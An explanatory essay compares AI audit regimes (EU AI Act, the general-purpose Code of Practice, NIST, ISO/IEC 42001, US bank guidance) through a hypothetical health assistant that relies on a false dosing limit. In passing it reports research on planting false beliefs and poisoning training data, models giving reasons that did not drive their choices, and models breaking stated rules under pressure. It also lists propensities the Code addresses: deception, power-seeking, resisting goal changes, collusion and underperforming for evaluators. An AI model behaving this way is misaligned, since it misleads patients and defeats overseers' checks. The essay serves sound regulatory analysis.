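# Why AI Regulation Audits Processes Rather Than What Models Believe

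## What an auditor of an AI system can examine

An audit is a methodical, independent check of whether a process, system or organisation meets standards that others set in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) starts from a similar definition and notes that audits of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer than audits of accounts or hospitals. Most rules that call for AI audits require the auditor to examine the developer's risk management, technical documents, logs and the people it has put in charge. Few require the auditor to examine which claims an AI model treats as true or which outcomes it tends to favour.

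### One assistant, three auditors

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers health questions. During training, the language model behind it learned the false claim that an adult may take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once if the day's total stays within 4,000 mg. The US label for 500 mg tablets limits a single dose to 1,000 mg.

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, when given a question from Reddit, mistakenly approved 2,000 mg twice a day because it had checked only the daily total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training data, making up 0.001% of the total. Harmful replies to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores did not change on the standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers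 use to compare models.

Three auditors visit the company. One reads its risk file to check whether the company listed wrong dosing advice as a hazard, who tested for it and when, who signed off the result, and what happens when a user complains. The company did all of this properly. A pharmacist reviewed the test plan and a named manager approved the release, so the assistant passes. The claim about 2,000 mg isn't in the file because nobody at the company knows about it.

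Another auditor puts 500 dosing questions to the assistant and marks the replies against the drug labels. Most of the questions ask whether enough hours have passed since the last dose or whether the day's total is too high, and the assistant does well on these. A few ask directly for the largest single dose, and the assistant gives the textbook answer because the developer had trained the model on very similar questions. It scores 97%, above the pass mark of 95%.

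The last auditor checks whether the model relies on the false claim. She rewords the question a dozen ways and reads the reasoning the model writes before answering. Then she asks it to write the code for a pill-reminder app, draw up a week's plan for a man with back pain, and estimate how many tablets a clinic should stock. The dose matters in each task, but she doesn't ask about it. She fails the assistant because the app accepts 2,000 mg as a single entry and the plan has the man taking four tablets at breakfast and four at bedtime.

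Researchers already run tests much like hers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They checked whether the wrong temperature appeared when the model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimated what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also argued with the model, and they used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to compare how the model represented the false claim with how it represented things it had learned in the ordinary way. When the researchers only stated a false fact in the prompt, the models used it in such tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. When they trained a model on tens of thousands of invented documents that presented the fact as true, the model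 usually stuck to it, though less firmly if the fact was absurd.

The three auditors can reach different verdicts on the same assistant. A two-person start-up may have built one that gives sound advice and relies on the right limit, but kept no record of hazards or tests. The auditor who reads files has to fail it, while the other two find no fault. A model may also rely on the right limit and still make mistakes when a user lists three earlier doses of two products. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, and even with the label facts in front of them the models got only between 46.5% and 67.0% right. A model that makes such mistakes can fail the 500 questions even though it contains no false claim. The auditor who looks for false claims can also miss some, because she finds only those she thinks to check. If the model has the wrong waiting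 time for ibuprofen and she examined only paracetamol, she passes it, where a broad set of dosing questions might have caught the error.

A *process audit* checks what the developer did, including its procedures, its records, who held which role, and which tests it ran. An *output test* checks what the system says or does on chosen inputs against a stated measure. A *content-level audit* examines which claims a model treats as true and which goals it favours, across many contexts rather than in one test. In practice these overlap. For example, a process auditor may well confirm that the developer ran an output test without repeating the test or assessing whether it was a good one.

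The result of an output test depends heavily on the measure used. Two of the models that Kousar and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, had nearly the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the doses that the labels forbid, while GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%. An auditor who set the pass mark on accuracy would treat the two models alike.

Even a detailed marking scheme can miss serious errors, because its writer cannot foresee every mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of a set of answers to medical questions, then marked the original and altered versions with the rubrics, or checklists of criteria, that three medical benchmarks use. The most common result was an unchanged score. In one pair, the planted error was a hundredfold overdose, and the scores did not reflect it. Wrong doses were among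 the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the project's clinicians agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment.

### What a model says and what it relies on

For audit purposes, a *belief* is a claim that a model relies on consistently when it answers, reasons and acts. This definition implies nothing about consciousness, so an auditor can use it without settling whether models have minds. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. The model will name Paris when asked for the capital, and it will also direct a traveller to Paris who wants to get there from the south of France. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) similarly counts a model as believing a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. The paper also warns that behaviour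 alone cannot prove belief, because a model can be trained to profess one. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria, but the working definition is enough to separate what a model says from what it relies on.

A model may give a reason that did not drive its choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the rating that had mattered most. They set similar choices between policies and between software products. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave each rating, and those weights predicted new choices about 80% of the time. The rating the model named matched the one these weights identified as most important in about 61% of cases overall and 57% of drug cases. Errors in the estimated weights may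 account for some of the mismatch. Still, an auditor who asked the model why it preferred a drug would often have recorded the wrong reason.

A model may also have the right information and act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small maze drawn in text. In three of the failures they describe, the model moved into a wall even though its answer to a separate question correctly stated that the wall blocked the way. A model's stated commitments are also an unreliable guide to its behavior. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model stated a strong or absolute commitment to its rules in every run, so an auditor who checked only those statements would have passed them all. Under pressure, the models then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model.

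A single reply is weak evidence of a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that an observer infers from many replies. In one of its three tasks, models read the records of 500 patients and answered 16 questions about each. The questions asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, whether to order a test, or whether to accept a bet on the result. The researchers used some of the replies to estimate the model's degree of belief about each patient as a single number, then used that number to predict the remaining replies. Across the three tasks, predictions for the most capable models put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions were much worse for weaker models, and it is less clear that "belief" describes anything in them.

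Two models can give the same answer but respond differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is how much new evidence it takes to shift that prediction. For example, two health assistants might both approve a dose of 2,000 mg, but when shown the drug label, one corrects itself while the other explains the label away. This difference matters greatly to a patient who has the packet at hand, but counting right and wrong answers would not reveal it.

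A content-level audit looks at a model's beliefs and at its *values*, or *propensities*, which are stable tendencies to favour some outcomes or kinds of action over others. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensities from capabilities by their effect on results. More capability helps, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a health assistant with too little caution approves overdoses, and one with too much is useless. Kousar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told GPT-5.4-mini to check dose, timing and missing information before it answered. The share of forbidden doses it approved fell from 22.8% to zero, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, which is lower than if it had answered yes to everything.

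The "stable" part of that definition needs checking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts, and the models' expressed preferences and values shifted substantially between contexts. Models' stated preferences can also differ from their actual ones, as people's do in surveys. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers tried to avoid this problem by making twenty models carry out the tasks they had chosen. An auditor who wants to know whether the health assistant favours reassuring its users over warning them would have to watch it do both, in more than one setting.

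### Why there is no list of beliefs to read

An auditor cannot open a language model and look up a claim, because of the way developers make these models. A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers start with random weights and feed in enormous quantities of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Developers then train the model to answer questions and follow instructions, using sample conversations and answers that people or other programs have graded. Ordinarily, nobody enters facts in a table at any stage. A claim about paracetamol that appears in thousands of documents leads to small changes across billions of weights, and the rest of the training changes those same weights. Where documents conflict, earlier research that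 Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that models lean towards the claim that occurs more often, or towards the source that looks more trustworthy.

A developer could search the training text, but this would not produce a list of the model's beliefs, because text can teach a claim without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides evidence of this. In its experiments, the training sentences gave a speaker's reactions, and the model could pick up the belief behind them. On that evidence, many forum posts by people pleased with how quickly four tablets worked might do as much to teach a model that four tablets is an acceptable dose as a sentence saying so. Verma and colleagues count the opacity of models trained on massive datasets among the main technical obstacles to auditing them. An auditor can request documents about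 a developer's processes, but has to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour or from measurements inside it.

### Three ways to write a rule

What auditors examine depends on what the law requires. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. *Technology-based regulation* prescribes how the firm acts, such as by requiring a factory to fit a particular kind of filter to its chimney. *Performance-based regulation* sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a workshop must keep its workers' exposure to a solvent below a limit, but may do so with better fans or a different solvent. *Management-based regulation* requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, without prescribing a design or a result. American meat and poultry plants, for instance, must work out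 where contamination could enter, choose where to control it, set their own limits at those points, and keep records that inspectors can read.

Any of these designs could apply to the health assistant. A technology-based rule might require it to look up every dose in an official database. A performance-based rule might cap the share of forbidden doses it approves on an agreed set of questions. A management-based rule would require the developer to identify wrong doses as a hazard, plan against them and document the work.

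Process audits suit management-based rules, and output tests suit performance-based ones. A rule that a model must not rely on false claims about doses would also be performance-based, since it fixes a result and leaves the training to the developer. But Coglianese and Lazer stress that performance standards require a government that can measure the result. They see the best case for management-based rules where the government cannot do this and where firms differ widely. Much of the dispute over AI audits is about whether anyone can measure a model's beliefs and values well enough to base a legal duty on them.

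There are broadly four positions on what auditors of an AI system should examine. Defenders of process rules want regulators to check how developers manage risk. They argue that developers know their own systems best and that there are few agreed measures of the results. Advocates of output testing reply that good paperwork is weak evidence of good behaviour, and that auditors should test the system itself. Others want auditors to also examine what models believe and value, because a model can do well on a test and act differently elsewhere. Critics of that proposal fear that a government with the power to judge a model's beliefs would soon decide what the model may tell people.

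## What the EU AI Act asks developers to show

The European Union's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Lawmakers modelled it on EU product-safety law, so a company must show that its system meets certain requirements before selling it. Those requirements depend on the system's *risk tier*, a legal category based mainly on how the system will be used. The European Commission's overview of the *AI Act* sets out four tiers. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on high-risk systems. For chatbots and tools that generate images or text, it mainly requires disclosure of AI use, and it sets no rules for most other systems.

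A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including sorting job applications, credit scoring, marking exams and remote biometric identification. AI is also high-risk if it is a product that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices, or a safety component of one. The health assistant that relies on a false claim about paracetamol would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed such an assessment. Otherwise, its maker might have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine.

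Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. The lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave Brussels more time. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

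### The duties for high-risk systems

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the Act's requirements into questions for companies, such as whether they have a risk management system, used high-quality data sets, and drew up technical documentation. Most of the questions concern work done by the *provider*, the Act's term for the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

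Article 9 requires the provider, throughout the system's life, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. These are process requirements, but the article also requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It gives no figures, so in practice the provider sets its own thresholds unless a standard supplies them. The company behind the health assistant had done all this, so an assessor might well find nothing wrong under Article 9 and never learn of the false claim.

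*EU AI Act questions and answers*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The provider must also look for harmful biases in the data and correct them. Of all the high-risk duties, this one comes closest to addressing the source of a model's beliefs, since a false claim about doses may well start as an error in a text. But checking the data does not reveal what the model learned from it. In the experiment by Alber and colleagues, a trace of misinformation was enough to do harm, and an assessor could easily approve a data set that contained so little.

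Articles 11 to 14 require the provider to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, build the system so that it logs events automatically, and give the organisations that use it adequate instructions. The provider must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and intervene. An auditor could later use the logs to see how the system behaved, but the provider's duty is to make logging possible.

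Article 15 deals more directly with outputs. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The article sets no minimum score, but it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Kousar and colleagues found that two models with almost equal accuracy differed in how often they approved overdoses, which a declaration of accuracy alone would not show.

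The same article requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and model poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with the training data or with a ready-made component. If someone had planted the claim about 2,000 mg, an assessor could ask why the provider's defences failed. If the model had learned it from careless forum posts, the assessor would have to treat it as a problem of accuracy or data quality. In either case, someone must first find the claim, and the article does not specify how to search for such claims.

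Article 17 is almost entirely about process. It requires a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions, and lists thirteen things the system must cover. These include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for testing and handling data, record-keeping, the reporting of serious incidents, and a framework that makes particular managers and staff responsible for each task. Smaller companies may have a smaller quality management system, but they must still ensure that their AI systems comply.

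Once the system is on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs. This evidence is largely the system's outputs, but the provider's duty is to have a monitoring system and a written plan for it. The original Act required the Commission to impose a template for these plans. The 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

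### Who carries out the assessment

Before sale, a high-risk system must go through a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43, providers do this assessment themselves, with no outsider involved, if the system is for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or any other use listed in Annex III except biometrics.

Annex VI requires three checks for this self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design and development processes and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. The documentation should contain the results of earlier tests, but none of these checks requires the provider to run the system again.

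Where the law requires outside assessment, an independent organisation approved by a member state, called a *notified body*, carries it out. Providers of biometric systems must use one unless they have fully applied recognised technical standards or, where available, specifications from the Commission. If they have, they may choose self-assessment instead. AI in medical devices and other regulated products is assessed under the procedure for that product. That assessment must cover the AI Act's requirements and, as the 2026 amendment made clear, the quality management system.

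A notified body working under Annex VII first examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires. It may ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again.

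Point 4.5 of Annex VII allows a notified body to access the trained model and its relevant parameters only as a last resort. For a language model, those parameters would include the weights. The notified body must need the access to assess conformity, have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and submit a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets continues to apply. Point 4.5 also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

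EU law therefore already allows the white-box access an auditor needs to use a probe. But the notified body may seek it only to check the Act's requirements, and none of these mentions what a model believes or which outcomes it favours. An auditor who suspected that the health assistant relied on a false claim would have to present this as a problem of accuracy, robustness or data quality, and explain why asking the assistant more questions would not settle it.

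### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad, and *harmonised standards* are supposed to make them precise. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write these technical documents, then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to show that its own method is good enough.

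The standards are well behind schedule. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

So the first duty with a European standard is the one most completely about process. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* lists what the standard covers, including roles and responsibilities, design controls, data governance and incident handling. The draft, *prEN 18286*, explains that "quality" can mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. From a certificate of quality in this sense, a patient could learn that the company is organised to obey the law, but not how often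 the assistant approves an overdose.

Future standards on accuracy or robustness could change this by setting measurement methods or even minimum results. They could also reduce outside scrutiny. Providers of biometric systems don't need a notified body if they apply harmonised standards in full, and some product manufacturers can avoid one similarly. If a standard included a poorly chosen metric, many providers would then use it in their self-assessments without outside review.

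### General-purpose models and their propensities

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. The model behind the health assistant would probably be one. The company that provides the model must follow these rules, whatever products others make with it.

Article 53 mainly requires documents. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. It directly requires them to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, an output test in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce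 systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

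The Code's safety and security chapter is the closest the EU rules come to auditing a model's values. It treats a model's propensities as a source of systemic risk, alongside its capabilities and the tools and access people give it. The propensities it lists include misalignment with human intentions or values, a tendency to hallucinate, discriminatory bias, disregard for the law, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. The chapter also lists deception among the ways people might lose control of a model.

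A signatory must consider these propensities when it identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must then run evaluations that are at least state of the art. These may examine the model's capabilities, propensities or effects, so the Code does not require a separate test of every propensity on the list. It also does not prescribe a particular test for deceptiveness or set a maximum rate of deceptive answers. The signatory must also guard against the model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by doing badly on purpose. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations and written reasoning.

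The signatory must next decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers that the signatory has defined itself. The Code requires these tiers to be based on what the model can do, and allows the signatory to add propensities. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. It reports its evaluations and reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must also describe how the signatory intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow and how it should rank them when they conflict. Many developers call such a description a model specification.

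If a signatory finds that its model lies to users to finish a task, it must consider whether the tendency could contribute to a loss of control, test it if the analysis of that risk calls for it, and explain its decision to the AI Office. These commitments don't cover tendencies that harm people without creating a systemic risk. Reassuring patients a little too readily would probably be one such tendency, even if thousands of health products used the model. The Code also treats hallucination as a tendency to measure, so an auditor could learn how often a model gives false answers without learning which false claims it consistently relies on.

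The Code also has limited legal force. The 2026 amendment states that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on an adequate code to show that they meet their obligations. Only a harmonised standard could give that presumption, and according to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

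### What the AI Office can do

The obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the powers the Commission now has. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

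The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters most for an audit of beliefs and values. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. To investigate systemic risks, the Office does not first have to show that the documents were inadequate, as a notified body must before it asks for a trained model. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an application programming interface, which lets software query the model, or through other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

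The steps the European Commission announced in August were mostly preparatory. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, the first meeting of a 60-member scientific panel, and the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. Wilson Sonsini explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its questions with the provider. These dialogues began before August and may become more intensive. If they fail, the Office can use its formal powers.

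Staffing may limit how often the AI Office does so. In May 2026 Christoph judged the Office significantly under-resourced, with a small unit for models with systemic risk and few qualified outside evaluators to draw on. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The amendment has since expanded the Office's work to include supervising many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these it can inspect premises, order access to a system, demand explanations of it and appoint outside auditors. Under the amendment, the Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

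### How far the Act audits process

| Provision | Main duty or power | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Manage risks and test before sale | Process, with output tests against thresholds the provider usually sets |
| Article 10 | Check and govern the data | Process |
| Articles 11–14 | Provide documents, logs, instructions and human oversight | Process |
| Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness; declare accuracy | Output |
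| Article 17 | Run a quality management system | Process |
| Article 43, Annex VI | Self-assessment | Process |
| Article 43, Annex VII | Assessment by a notified body | Process, then output tests if needed; model internals as a last resort |
| Article 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Process, using evidence from outputs |
| Article 53 | Document a general-purpose model | Process |
| Article 55 and the Code | Evaluate models with systemic risk | Process and output, including some propensities |
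| Article 92 | Commission evaluates a general-purpose model | Output, possibly internals |

Other regulation follows the same pattern. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) compared the Act with data protection law and with British rules for online platforms and financial services. Under all four, firms comply mainly by governing themselves. They identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work well for AI systems that act on their own, because it depends on people foreseeing what those systems will do.

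The Act does contain a rule that targets outputs directly. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Selling a system that was not built for this purpose breaks the ban only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An authority would therefore have to examine both what the system produces and what the provider did to prevent it.

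For high-risk systems, the Act largely audits process. Output tests are compulsory, but the provider usually chooses the measure and judges the results, and outsiders can examine the model's internals only as a last resort. This is less true of the most advanced general-purpose models, whose providers must test how the models behave. Signatories of the Code must also take account of tendencies such as power-seeking, and the Commission may send in its own experts. Those experts could investigate whether a model tends to deceive people, but no provision requires them to do so, or requires anyone to establish which claims a model treats as true.

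## What NIST and the rules for banks and medical devices ask for

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Many American companies instead use the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. Its four core functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

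### One risk through the four functions

Suppose the company behind the health assistant adopts the framework and starts with the risk of false medical advice. NIST's companion guide for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), calls this risk *confabulation*, which means confidently presenting false content. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

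*Govern* applies to the whole organisation and produces only documents. In them, the company sets a policy on medical content, makes one manager responsible for it, and decides how much risk it will accept.

Under *map*, the company describes the setting in which people will use the assistant. It notes that adults in pain will ask about over-the-counter drugs, that many will not check the answer with a pharmacist, and that too much paracetamol can damage the liver. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Most of this is also paperwork, although the estimates may draw on complaints about earlier products.

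The testing comes under *measure*. The company chooses its metrics, puts its 500 dosing questions to the assistant and records the score of 97%. It should also write down the risks it cannot measure. For generative AI, NIST also suggests not drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests. A company that followed this advice might have the assistant write a pill-reminder app as well, and discover that the assistant relies on the false limit of 2,000 mg. But a company could still report that it had measured the risk if it asked only the 500 questions.

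Under *manage*, the company decides whether to release the assistant and what to do about the risks it has found. It might add a warning, make the assistant look up doses in a database, or set a rule for switching it off. After release, the company monitors complaints and errors, which gives it some new measurements. If nobody has found the false claim by then, the company has no reason to plan for it.

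NIST's definition of confabulation also covers answers that contradict what the system said earlier in the same conversation. One way to look for contradictions is to ask a question many times and compare the replies. This test would not expose the health assistant's false limit, which appears only in other tasks.

The framework has no pass mark. NIST lets each organisation apply it according to its own requirements, resources and tolerance for risk, so two companies could get the same score, make opposite decisions about release, and both be following the framework. A practical reason for this freedom is that a fixed threshold would require agreement on what to measure, and NIST describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as generally immature in its guide to generative AI.

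Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is still the current version. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST's page for the framework still described the revision as in progress. Even with the word "misinformation" deleted, a company could still treat a wrong dose as a problem of accuracy or safety. The government's purchasing rules on the neutrality of language models deal much more directly with what models say. NIST is also planning a guide for operators of critical infrastructure, and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

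### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can say it follows NIST's framework without being inspected. If it wants outside confirmation, it can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI.

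The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems, but it chooses the tests and the pass criteria itself.

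An outside certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and checks records to see whether the organisation does what the standard and its own procedures require. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It covers the management system, not the accuracy or safety of any model, and its stated scope may leave out some of the organisation's products.

At the health company, the certification auditor would confirm that someone ran the dosing questions, that a manager reviewed the score, and that staff followed up the failures. She would not have to question the assistant herself. Unlike NIST's framework, certification includes an independent check that the company has procedures and follows them. In the EU, however, the certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

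### How banks check their models

US bank regulators were supervising models long before chatbots existed. Most of these are statistical models that estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a bank could lose if markets fall. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number.

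On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three main parts of the older approach to validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To check *conceptual soundness*, a validator examines a model's design, assumptions and data. If a mortgage model assumes that house prices in different regions never fall at the same time, the validator can object to that assumption before any borrower defaults. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others.

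Validating a bank's model comes close to a content-level audit, because the validator examines the model's assumptions as well as how well it predicts. This is practical in banking because people usually chose the main assumptions and wrote them down. In a simple credit scorecard, a validator can read off how many points an applicant gets for income, but a language model has no such list to check.

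*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If the borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so a count within two standard deviations, from about 172 to 228, would be unremarkable. A count of 290 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected number.

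The bank would then have to find out why. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case their defaults were not independent and the calculated range was too narrow. The regulators set no limit on the size of the error, so each bank sets its own thresholds and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model whose error exceeds them.

*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether a model still works as customers, products and markets change. A model built on the records of salaried employees may do badly once the bank starts lending to self-employed drivers. The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

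None of this is binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Nonbinding documents can still shape what an industry does. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the 2011 version.

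### The gap for generative AI in banking

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, a definition that fits a model that predicts loan defaults much better than a chatbot. A bank must still decide what controls its chatbot needs, but the regulators' guidance on comparing predictions with outcomes does not apply to the chatbot.

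The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, regulators were questioning banks about their AI but were not yet being prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

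The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), changed the government's term. The new term covers the same technologies, including ordinary ones.

The framework has sixteen components, from governance and privacy to testing and internal audit. Examiners may judge an AI system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much power the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible way to decide which systems to examine first, but examiners still need a way to establish that a system works.

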